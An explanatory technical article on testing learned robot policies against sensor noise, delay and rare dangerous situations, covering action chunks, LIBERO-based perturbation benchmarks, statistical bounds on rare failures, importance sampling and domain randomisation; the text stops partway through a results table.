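# Testing robot policies against sensor noise, delay and rare dangerous situations

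## What is tested, and where things can go wrong

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses, and often a written instruction, into the robot's next movements. Older industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed, whereas a learned policy is trained, usually on recordings of people steering a robot through a task by remote control. Robustness testing examines how such a policy behaves when conditions differ from those recordings, such as when a lens is dirty, a command arrives late, or an object is somewhere it never appeared in the training data. Testers deliberately introduce these changes, called perturbations, in simulators and on real robot arms. This testing matters more as robots move from factory lines into homes, offices and shops. Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that a policy in these settings needs reliability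 as well as demonstrated capability.

### One task, once round the loop

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used set of simulated household tasks. One task is "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", in which a single robot arm has the soup tin, the basket and some other groceries in front of it. A rollout (or episode) is one complete attempt, from the starting position to success, failure or time-out. The success rate is the share of rollouts that end in success.

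The loop begins with sensing. At time $t$ the robot collects an observation $o_t = (I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$ (notation from Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*), where $I_t$ is the camera images, $\ell_t$ is the instruction, and $q_t$ is proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles and hand position. The cameras show where the tin is, and proprioception gives the position of the hand that has to reach it.

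The next step is computing. The policy, written $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, takes the observation $o_t$ and produces movements $A_t$. Most of the policies in current robustness tests are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts from a model that has already learned from images and text, mostly from the web, and is trained further to output robot movements. The term dates from a model called RT-2. A VLA goes directly from observation to movement, while a world-action model generates the future scene and the movements together (*World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, 2026). For the soup tin, a world-action model predicts the tin rising in the gripper as well as the motion that lifts it. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 policies on a common scale. A VLA ranked first, and world-action models took second to eighth place except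 for sixth, which went to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no robot training.

To move the arm, the policy nearly always outputs a target position, either joint angles or a location for the hand, rather than a force. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a separate motor controller compares this target with the arm's actual position up to 1,000 times a second and applies a turning force that grows with the gap. The robot then takes a new observation and the loop starts again.

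### Why the policy is blind between observations

The parts of this loop run at very different speeds. A VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute its output, according to Zhang and Deng, but the joint controllers need a new target at least 50 times a second. Each tick of the controller is a control step. At 50 ticks a second, a step lasts 20 milliseconds, so a 300-millisecond computation spans 15 steps. Engineers call the time from observation to finished output the inference delay. If the policy produced one movement at a time, the arm would be idle for most of this delay.

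The usual remedy is for the policy to output an action chunk, a sequence of $H$ future movements $A_t = (a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$, from one observation. The robot executes all or part of the chunk before the policy uses another observation. Chunks typically last between half a second and two seconds. They keep the arm moving, and because the policy makes fewer decisions per rollout, small errors have fewer chances to compound.

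However, the policy cannot correct a chunk once the robot has started executing it. Suppose the chunk is 50 steps long, or one second of motion, and the tin slips out of the gripper after the fifth step. The arm keeps moving the empty gripper towards the basket for the remaining 45 steps, which take 0.9 seconds. If the robot then takes a new image and computes for 0.3 seconds, it first responds to the slip 1.2 seconds after it happens. Many systems avoid the pause by computing the next chunk while the arm is still executing the current one, but if the tin slips just after the robot takes the new image, the next chunk does not account for the slip either. The motor controller reacts to disturbances throughout, but only by holding the arm to the commanded positions, even if they no longer make sense.

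*DREAM-Chunk* (2026) defines this staleness as the difference between the movement the robot executes $\tau$ steps into a chunk and the first movement the same policy would output if it ran again on the current scene. The difference stays small in an undisturbed rollout. When chance events push the scene off its expected course, the difference grows, especially towards the end of the chunk.

How often a robot should observe seems to depend on its policy. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) points out that policies from reinforcement learning, and controllers that plan ahead with a model, do best at the fastest replanning rate. Policies that imitate demonstrations so often do worse with short chunks, and the paper notes that there is no settled explanation for this. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness test built on LIBERO, tested five policies under five mid-task changes,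 such as a moved target or a new obstacle. Average success was 21.6% when the robot executed whole chunks, 24.1% when it stopped halfway to observe again, and 19.2% when it executed only an eighth of each chunk. Frequent observation helped some of the policies and hurt others, so any test of delay or surprise has to report chunk length.

### Where trouble enters

Faults can enter at every point of the loop. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 perturbations by where they act (vision, language, proprioception, action or environment) and runs each at three strengths. The table applies slightly finer categories to the soup tin example. Its settings come from *LIBERO-MOR*, except the one for computation time, which comes from *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

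| Place on the loop | What can happen to the soup task | Example of a tested setting |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Something in front of the lens hides the tin | A patch covers 10%, 20% or 40% of the image |
| Joint readings | The readings put the hand beside its true position | Random errors with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 cm |
| Instruction | A speech recogniser garbles "alphabet soup" | Each character has a 3%, 10% or 24% chance of corruption |
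| Computation time | The movements answer a scene that has since changed | A temporary delay holds up observations or results |
| Command channel | Commands arrive late or vanish | A delay of 1, 3 or 5 steps; a loss of 5%, 10% or 20% of commands |
| Motors | The arm stops short of its target or overshoots | Random errors of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 in normalised command units |
| Scene | The tin is heavier or more slippery than in training | Mass and friction vary by up to a factor of two either way |

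Some of these are hard to tell apart by their effects. Slow computation and a slow channel both make commands reach the arm late, but a faster processor fixes only slow computation. A change in the scene and a splash on the lens both alter the camera image, though the splash leaves the scene itself unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore classify by the point of intervention, regardless of any effects later in the loop.

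Corrupt camera images or joint readings give the policy false information, and the next observation may be just as false. When a motor overshoots, the inputs are still accurate, so the next image shows the error and the policy has a chance to correct it if that image comes soon enough. Timing also matters because only a change that occurs during the rollout can happen while the policy is partway through an action chunk. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* separates 20 such changes from 22 that are in place before the rollout starts.

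### What a test can ask

Task success is by far the easiest thing to measure. A program checks the final scene, for example whether the tin is in the basket, and counts the successes. Nearly all the large robustness tests report little else. Chen and colleagues themselves acknowledge this limit, and say a fuller test would also record recovery time, partial progress and the quality of the motion.

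A task failure means that the goal was still unmet when the rollout ended. A dangerous failure means that the robot harmed a person, an object or itself, or came close to doing so. A dangerous failure can happen in a rollout that counts as a success, for example when an arm knocks a glass off the table and then drops the soup into the basket. A task failure can also be harmless, as when the arm stops halfway with the tin held safely. A robot with a 95% success rate could therefore cause dangerous events in any share of its rollouts, while one with a 50% success rate might cause none.

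The motor controller is one reason to keep the two separate. It cannot distinguish contact that the task requires from contact with an obstacle. If a hand stops the arm from reaching its commanded position, the gap persists and the force rises until, as Zhang and Deng put it, "something yields or a limit trips". Half a second of blindness matters little if the tin has rolled away, but it matters a great deal if a person's wrist is between the gripper and the basket. In that case, the safeguards have to sit below the policy, in force sensors, compliant joints or torque limits.

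A robot can be tested on whether it responds sensibly to its own uncertainty. A policy may be uncertain because its training never covered the situation it is in, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. A useful robot would detect this and slow down, pause, ask or refuse. Agia's dissertation develops monitors for detection, which run beside the policy and flag an impending failure when its behaviour becomes inconsistent or the task stops progressing. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* offers suggestive evidence about the response, from an experiment in which the robot was made to pause after a mid-task disturbance before it went on. For π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, average success rose from 73.8% to 92.7%, and three other policies gained even more. For OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, it fell from 64.6% to 48.9%. Because the experimenters imposed the pause, the experiment shows how pausing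 can affect success, but not whether any of these policies would have paused unprompted.

Ordinary scoring penalizes such caution. A robot that stops because it cannot find the tin runs out of time, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, like most tests, counts a time-out as a failure, just as it does dropping the tin. Measuring sensible refusals requires a separate experiment.

### LIBERO and its ceiling

Many of these tests build on LIBERO, so its construction affects what they can find. Liu and colleagues designed it to study how a robot keeps learning new tasks without losing old ones, not to measure robustness. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations by human experts. Current work mostly uses 40 of them, in four suites of ten. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl's starting position varies. LIBERO-Object varies the object the robot must handle, such as a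 soup tin. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and changes what the robot must do with them. LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove.

A run succeeds when every logical condition on a fixed list holds, such as In(A, B) for "A is in B" or Open(X) for "X is open". The simulation stops at that moment, so it does not record what the arm would have done next. The conditions do not cover collisions, excessive force or damage to other objects.

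A standard LIBERO evaluation, as in *DeepInsight II* (2026), runs each task 50 times, for 2,000 rollouts per policy. By 2026 the leading policies succeeded in nearly all of them. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports average success rates between 96.52% and 98.10% for six models. *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 rollouts, and 100% success with the soup tin. Yang and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated once the best policy is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. LIBERO reached that point within 12 months of its release.

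High scores on LIBERO prove less than they seem to. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a model with only 0.09 billion parameters and no component for processing language, and it scored at or near the best published results. LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes, so a policy can do well by reproducing familiar motions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* illustrates this with the soup task. When the experimenters moved the tin, the policy still reached for where the tin usually stood in training. When they removed the tin, the policy still went through the grasp, and when they replaced the instruction with meaningless words, it moved in nearly the same way. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that such examples do not establish memorisation as the cause, but they do show that a policy with a near-perfect score may be ignoring both the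 tin and the instruction.

Even without perturbations, a policy's score varies between test set-ups. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 succeeds in 97.88% of rollouts in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, 95.00% in the tests of Chen and colleagues, who cap every rollout at 220 steps, and 90.4% on the eight tasks that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* sets aside for evaluation. These differences are as large as some of the effects that testers look for, so a perturbed score can be interpreted only alongside an unperturbed score from the same set-up.

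A saturated benchmark can be replaced with a harder one, and several exist. Perturbing LIBERO instead keeps the task, the goal and the success check the same while changing one condition, so the source of any drop in success is known. Across the seven policies that Chen and colleagues tested, success averaged between 40% and 63% under perturbation, compared with 79% to 97% without it. Those figures count only whether the tin ended up in the basket, so a rollout in which the arm crushed something on the way would still count as a success.

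## How many trials a claim about rare failures needs

A test's success rate is only an estimate of the rate the robot would reach over unlimited rollouts. The difference matters most when failures are rare, because a short test may not produce any.

### What a clean record rules out

The standard model treats rollouts as independent, each with the same unknown failure probability $p$. The number of failures $k$ in $n$ rollouts then follows a binomial distribution:

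$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For a clean record, $k = 0$, this reduces to $(1-p)^n$. A robot that often fails will rarely produce a long clean record, so the record rules out high values of $p$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation follows from $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and works well for more than about 30 rollouts. Drug-safety specialists call it the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The 95% means that, over many tests, limits calculated this way lie above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time.

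Establishing these limits on real hardware takes a long time. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026), one experimenter ran about 150 trials in three days with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The table uses that pace of 50 trials a day.

| Rollouts without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Days of testing |
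|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.4 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 |
| 299 | 1% | 6 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 60 |
| 8,320 | 0.036% (3.6 in 10,000) | 166 |

A perfect score on one LIBERO task, usually 50 successes out of 50, is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The limit varies slightly with the convention used. For 20 successes out of 20, the table allows 14% failures, while the two-sided limit in the survey *Physical AI* (2026) allows 16.8%.

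Even a robot that is more reliable than required can often fail a test that allows no failures. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 3.6 in 10,000 and a robot's true rate is half that. It has a 22% chance of completing 8,320 rollouts without a failure, so it would fail the test nearly four times out of five. A tester can plan for this by allowing one failure in about 13,200 rollouts, or two in about 17,500, which gives the same upper limit on the failure rate. The tester has to fix the allowed number of failures in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

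When failures do occur, the Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning by finding the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance. ThinkWAM failed in 26 of 2,000 LIBERO rollouts, an observed rate of 1.3% with an upper limit of about 1.8%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide whether a policy is acceptable under a given level of sensor and motor noise. It avoids the more familiar normal approximation, which is unreliable for failure rates near 0 and 1. For instance, the approximation gives a margin of error of zero when there are no failures.

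GS and colleagues count a rollout as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so a policy cannot look safe by ending its rollouts early. Testers can use the same formula to get a separate upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures, provided that the test detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, makes the same point about drug trials, where a count of zero means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects. LIBERO's success check does not detect collisions, so even a million successful rollouts would give no upper bound on the collision rate.

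Few robot studies run enough rollouts to measure rare failures well. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten per task, which gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 for conclusions about single tasks. One of the stricter protocols in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) requires 50 rollouts per condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. Even 200 rollouts without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of 1.5%.

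### Sampling danger more often

Most rollouts of a reliable robot go well and add little information about its failures. Importance sampling runs more of the rollouts in dangerous situations, then corrects the estimated failure rate for this oversampling.

Let $P(s)$ be the probability of situation $s$ in ordinary use. The tester chooses another distribution $q(s)$, called the proposal, in which dangerous situations are more common. The tester then draws $N$ situations from $q$, runs a rollout in each, and records $f_i = 1$ for a failure and $f_i = 0$ for a success. Each result gets a weight equal to the situation's ordinary probability divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure rate is the weighted average:

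$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(s_i)\, f_i, \qquad w(s) = \frac{P(s)}{q(s)}$$

The factor $q(s)$ cancels in the expected value, so the estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every situation in which the robot can fail.

Suppose the soup tin stands at the edge of the table in 1% of uses, and the robot fails in 10% of those cases but never otherwise. The true failure rate is then 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary rollouts, the tester can expect ten with the tin at the edge and one failure. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the true rate.

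Now the tester puts the tin at the edge in half of the 1,000 rollouts. About 50 of those 500 rollouts fail, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 0.1%, but its standard error is only 0.014 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 rollouts to get the same standard error.

### How the weights can mislead

The example assumes that the robot never fails when the tin is away from the edge. If it fails in 0.2% of those scenes, perhaps because of a reflection on the tin, the true failure rate is about 0.3%. A tester who put the tin at the edge in every trial would still estimate 0.1% with a small standard error, and nothing in the results would reveal the mistake.

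The half-and-half proposal includes 500 ordinary scenes, but there is a 37% chance that none of them fails, in which case the estimate is again about 0.1%. If one fails, its weight is 1.98, as much as 99 edge failures, and the estimate triples. A proposal with 99% edge scenes is worse. Its estimates are correct on average over many tests, but hardly any single test comes close to the true rate. About 98% of tests would give an estimate near 0.1%, and most of the rest would give about 10%, because a single ordinary failure would have a weight of 99.

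Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, address both problems. They first search for the failure regions, then fit a proposal constrained so that the estimate has finite variance. But they warn that finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of samples. Failures with several separate causes, like the table edge and the reflection, are especially hard to handle. The popular cross-entropy method, which refines a proposal in stages towards ever rarer failures, becomes less stable with them, according to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025). A deliberate search for failures needs no weights, but it cannot show how common the failures are.

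### A walking robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to Go2, a four-legged robot walking over uneven ground in simulation. A rollout failed if the robot fell, got stuck, ran out of time or hit something too hard with its body or thigh. The original policy failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. Ordinary sampling would need about 2,800 rollouts on average to produce one failure, and 280,000 to produce 100.

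The proposal came from a "criticality world model", a small neural network trained on the outcomes of earlier rollouts. It predicted only the risk of failure, not how the scene would change. At each step, it scored 10,000 possible bumps and hollows of different positions, widths and heights, and the simulator drew the riskier ones more often. A small uniform component of the proposal kept every terrain possible. Each rollout's weight was the product of the weights at its steps.

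The original policy failed at least 681 times in 119,920 weighted rollouts, whereas the same number of ordinary rollouts would have produced about 43 failures. If the failures all had equal weights, the estimate would be as precise as one from 1.9 million ordinary rollouts. The true gain is smaller because the weights vary, and He and colleagues caution that it has to be judged from the actual weights and outcomes.

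The risk scores were also used to train a specialist policy for dangerous terrain and to decide when the robot switched to it. After six rounds of training, the combined system had an estimated failure rate of 2.43 in 10,000, which a better switching threshold lowered to 1.47. However, because training, switching and evaluation all use the same model, its errors affect all three. If it underestimates the risk of some kind of terrain, the specialist is trained little on that terrain and the evaluation seldom samples it.

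He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials with a real arm that put a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.72% (1.3% to 6.6%). They report an effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, of 12.4, meaning that the weights were as uneven as if about 12 trials had counted equally and the rest not at all. A low value is a warning about the weights, but it does not directly measure how precise the failure-rate estimate is. In the soup example, the effective sample size is only 510 for 1,000 rollouts, even though the estimate is as precise as one from 53,000 ordinary rollouts.

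### A guarantee for a finite number of rollouts

A standard error is calculated from the same sample as the estimate, so it doesn't account for heavily weighted failures missing from that sample. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that accounts for them. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a controlled system should meet its specification, such as staying above a minimum height. Engineers often calculate the set from a simplified model, so some of its starting conditions may fail in a more accurate simulator. The upper limit applies to the probability of such a failure.

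The method first puts a ceiling on the weights. With probability $\alpha$, it draws a starting condition from a region where failures seem likely, and otherwise it draws from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed $W_{\max} = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true failure rate is at most

$$\epsilon = \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W_{\max}\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

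Here $\bar{Z}$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat{V}$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. This empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance instead of assuming the worst possible one. The final term allows for the chance that the observed variance is below the true variance.

One of the two tests involved a car braking behind another. The candidate set was based on strong brakes, but the simulated car had weaker ones and crashed from 0.845% of the starting conditions. The gap between the limit and the true rate shrank roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of simulations, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for ordinary sampling. In the other test, a simulated quadrotor had a true failure rate of about 1.37%. After a million simulations, the weighted method gave a limit of 1.38% and the ordinary method 1.43%, both at 99.9999% confidence.

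This certificate doesn't help with short tests in which no rollout fails, because the first two terms are zero but the last remains. At 95% confidence with $\alpha = 0.5$, the last term is about $17/N$, so ruling out a failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000 would take about 48,000 rollouts without a failure, compared with 8,320 without the certificate. The method helps when the proposal produces enough failures to measure.

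### The same scene with and without the fault

Robustness tests mostly measure how much a fault lowers the success rate, and comparing two success rates also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A paired test usually needs fewer. The tester runs each scene twice, with the same task, starting position and random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's random choices), but adds the fault only once. Some scenes are hard and others are easy, and in an unpaired test one condition may happen to get more of the hard ones. Pairing removes this source of noise. For results $A$ and $B$,

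$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the covariance is positive when the same scenes tend to be hard in both conditions.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 180 of 200 scenes without a fault and in 160 of 200 with it. If the two conditions used different scenes, the ten-point drop would have a standard error of 3.5 points. If they used the same scenes, and the fault turned 24 successes into failures and four failures into successes, the standard error would be 2.5 points. An unpaired test would need about 385 rollouts per condition to reach the same precision.

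When two conditions are tested on the same scenes, only the scenes with different outcomes show which condition is better. McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would split those scenes at least as unevenly. *LEAF* (2026) uses it to compare two robot agent systems. Eight task instances were solved only by one system and one only by the other, which gives $p = 0.039$. He and colleagues ran their improved system and the original on the same 1,000 scenes of a simulated two-armed benchmark. The improved system fixed 19 failures and introduced eight, which gives $p = 0.052$, so the evidence for an improvement is a little weaker even though the test was much larger.

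LIBERO-MOR (Chen et al.) matches every perturbed rollout to a clean one with the same task, seed and starting state. It reuses the same 200 clean rollouts per policy for all 66 combinations of perturbation and strength, so each policy needs 13,400 rollouts instead of 26,400. But an unlucky set of clean rollouts would shift all 66 comparisons in the same direction.

Pairing also works on real robots, if less exactly. Gläßer and colleagues had Spot and a wheeled robot called Stretch open doors and drawers in randomly arranged IKEA shelves, over 568 trials in two laboratories. On the same arrangements, Spot opened 92.7% of the drawers and Stretch 58.1%. Across small sets of different arrangements, Spot scored as low as 65.0% and Stretch as high as 70.7%, so an unlucky choice could have reversed the ranking. For $K$ arrangements per robot, of which a share $r$ is common to both, they approximate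 the variance of the difference as

$$\frac{2\left[(1-r)\,\sigma^2 + B/J\right]}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variation in difficulty between arrangements, $B$ is the noise in a single attempt and $J$ is the number of attempts at each task. More attempts reduce only the noise term. With half of the arrangements shared, the smallest detectable difference for doors fell from 33.3 percentage points to 25.6, and the one for drawers fell from 23.2 points to 18.3. They advise against sharing all of them, because developers could tune their robots to a known test set.

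Pairing seeds does not reduce variance if the paired results are uncorrelated, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows for economic simulations. A severe fault can weaken the correlation by sending the arm along a different path early in the trial, after which the shared seed no longer produces comparable events.

### Where the test situations come from

Every limit in this section assumes that the test situations are independent draws from the conditions of use. Rollouts that have too much in common, for example the same starting scene, are not independent. He and colleagues ran each of 2,000 LIBERO starting scenes three times and rightly did not count the 6,000 rollouts as separate scenes. LIBERO has only 50 official starting states per task. Running each one a thousand times would give a very tight limit for those states but no information about any others.

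Matching the test conditions to real use is harder. If the soup tin stands at the edge in 5% of uses rather than 1%, the failure rate in the original example is 0.5% instead of 0.1%, however many rollouts the tester ran. Someone who measures the new share can correct the estimate by changing the weights, without new rollouts. Robustness scores rarely include such measurements. Chen and colleagues give their 22 perturbations equal weight and acknowledge that a robot with frequent communication delays would need a different mix. The figure of 3.6 in 10,000 for the walking robot applies to terrain drawn evenly from a grid, and real streets and gardens may not resemble that terrain.

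Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, point out that testers cannot calculate exact weights because they don't know exactly how situations are distributed in either the simulator or the real world. They instead calculate the worst performance over all distributions within a chosen distance $k$ of the simulator's, and use it to rank walking policies before trying them on a real robot. Applied to a failure rate $p$, their constraint allows a worst case of $p + \sqrt{k\,p(1-p)}$. With $k = 0.01$, a failure rate of 10% could rise to 13%, but a rate of 3.6 in 10,000 could rise to about 23 in 10,000, more than six times as high. A mismatch that barely affects an ordinary success rate can therefore invalidate a claim about rare failures. Running more simulations cannot determine the right $k$, which depends on how the simulator differs from the places where people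 will use the robot.

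## Randomised simulators: sensing, motors and timing

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, and engineers rarely know in advance where the two will differ. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings at random, so that a policy runs in many versions of the world instead of one. Engineers use it mainly for training, in the hope that the real robot will behave like one more version. The same random variation can also be used to test a policy, but a high score means less if the test only repeats the faults from training.

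### The algorithm

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, write the method as an optimisation problem:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_\phi}\left[J^{(m)}(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

Here $m$ is one version of the simulator, $\pi_\theta$ is a policy with network weights $\theta$, and $J^{(m)}$ is the policy's expected total reward (a score for good behaviour) in that version. The versions are drawn from a distribution $p_\phi$, whose ranges $\phi$ the engineer sets. Training searches for the weights that earn the most reward on average across versions. The formula doesn't include the real robot, so success on it depends on choosing ranges that make some of the versions resemble it.

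In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied this to a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target on a table. They set a range of values for each of 95 parameters, including the mass of each link, the puck's friction, sensor noise and the time between commands. Joint damping, for example, ranged from 0.2 to 20 times its default value. They sampled it on a logarithmic scale, which made a value between 0.2 and 2 as likely as one between 2 and 20. Uniform sampling would have put 91% of the draws above 2.

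The engineer also has to decide how often to draw new values. An arm's mass stays the same throughout a task, so the simulator drew masses once per episode, but it drew new sensor errors at every step. A policy with memory can infer a value that stays constant. Peng and colleagues therefore gave their policy a memory of past states and commands instead of the true parameter values, so that it could infer, for instance, how slippery the puck was.

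Training used about 100 million steps, or more than 46 days of robot time, which a 100-core cluster simulated in about eight hours. The policy then controlled a real arm without further training and succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A network without memory, trained with the same randomisation, succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. Another network without memory, trained in a single fixed simulator, failed all ten of its trials.

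To find out which parameters mattered, Peng and colleagues retrained the policy with some of them held fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% (of 17 trials) with a constant time between commands, and 25% (of 12 trials) with no sensor noise in training. The last two samples are small, but their exact 95% intervals (10% to 56% and 5% to 57%) do not overlap with the interval for full randomisation (72% to 98%). The intervals account for chance variation between trials, but not for differences between policies produced by training the same network again.

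### From random textures to a Rubik's Cube

Early work randomised what the robot saw. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, as described in He and Xu's survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026). The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, although it was trained without real images. Peng and colleagues then extended randomisation to dynamics and timing.

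In 2018, Tan and colleagues found that randomising the dynamics was not enough to make their policy for a four-legged robot work on hardware. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomised what remained uncertain. Randomisation can cover uncertain values in the simulator's equations, but it cannot add effects that the equations leave out. For example, if a simulated motor reaches every commanded speed instantly, randomising masses and frictions will not teach the policy to handle a motor that lags.

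OpenAI then automated the choice of ranges in 2019, for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Its method, automatic domain randomisation, centres each range on a calibrated value and widens it as the policy improves, so training becomes harder only when the policy performs well enough. The engineer still has to choose which parameters to vary, and He and Xu find that the choice of ranges remains largely trial and error.

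### How simulators model noise and delay

The delay ranges used in training vary widely across published work. In *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024), Atanassov, Ding and colleagues trained a four-legged Go1 robot to jump, with delays of a few hundredths of a second. In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues trained a KUKA industrial arm with delays of up to one second.

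| Study | Sensing | Motors | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, pushing arm | New random error each step, with a standard deviation of 5% of each reading's usual variation | Controller gains 0.5 to 2 times default | 40 ms between commands, plus a random extra that averages 1 to 8 ms |
| Atanassov and colleagues, jumping robot | Joint angles off by up to 0.02 radians (about 1.1 degrees) | Motor strength and controller gains 0.9 to 1.1 times default | Delay of 0 to 40 ms per episode, plus or minus 5 ms per step |
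| Josifovski and colleagues, KUKA arm | New random error each step, up to 10% | Stiffness and damping settings each from 1 to 100 | Delay of 0 to 1 second, redrawn each step |

In the pushing task, the extra time follows an exponential distribution, which occasionally produces long waits. When the average is 8 ms, about one step in 20 takes at least 24 ms extra.

For the jumping robot, the simulator draws one delay per episode and then shifts it slightly at every step. The upper end of the delay range is 40 ms in the paper's table but 50 ms in its main text. The policy runs 50 times a second, so 40 ms is two control steps. It receives the last 20 steps (0.4 seconds) of readings and commands, from which it may be able to infer the current delay. The real robot jumped 90 cm forward and made nine consecutive jumps on soft grass, though its policy had trained only on flat ground. However, Atanassov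 and colleagues compared training curricula, not delay ranges, so we can't tell from these results how much the random delays helped.

A fixed delay, a varying delay and a lost message cause different problems. Suppose a robot's hand moves towards the soup tin at 20 cm per second. With a fixed delay of 40 ms, every image shows the hand 8 mm behind its true position. This error is constant at a given speed, so a policy trained with the delay can learn to correct for it.

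If the delay varies between 0 and 40 ms, the error varies between 0 and 8 mm, and even the best constant correction can be wrong by 4 mm. Varying delay distorts speed estimates more. If one image is 40 ms old when it arrives and the next arrives 20 ms later with no delay, the hand appears to cover 60 ms worth of motion in 20 ms, three times its real speed.

When a command is lost, the outcome depends on what the motor controller does without it. Holding the last target position stops the arm, while repeating the last velocity keeps it moving. If the lost command was "move 5 mm to the left", the arm stays 5 mm short until the policy corrects the error, whereas a late command would still have moved it. Commands can also be lost in runs. A channel that drops 20% of commands independently will drop three in a row about twice in a rollout of 250 steps. Success with a constant delay is therefore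 weak evidence that a policy can handle jitter or lost messages, and *LIBERO-MOR* sensibly tests late and lost commands separately.

### Latency, torque and noise on a KUKA arm

Josifovski and colleagues compared ways of randomising on one simple task. Two joints of the KUKA arm had to bring its hand to a target and keep it there. The score was the negative of the accumulated distance from the target, with a penalty for stopping early, so values closer to zero are better. A conventional calculation of the joint angles scored −77.5 on the real arm.

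To set the ranges, the researchers took a policy trained without randomisation and increased each fault in simulation until performance dropped by more than 10%. They didn't measure the real arm's delay or noise. The simulator draws delays of up to one second, with an average of half a second. But it draws a new delay at every 20 ms step and never replaces an observation with an older one, so by a simple calculation the policy typically acts on information about 0.15 seconds old.

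The team trained policies at two maximum joint speeds, 57 and 20 degrees per second, and tested all of them at 20. Score ranges in the table cover the six possible orders of latency, torque and noise.

| Randomisation in training | Real-arm score, trained fast | Stopped at a joint limit | Real-arm score, trained slow | Stopped at a joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −142.5 | 46% | −129.1 | 10% |
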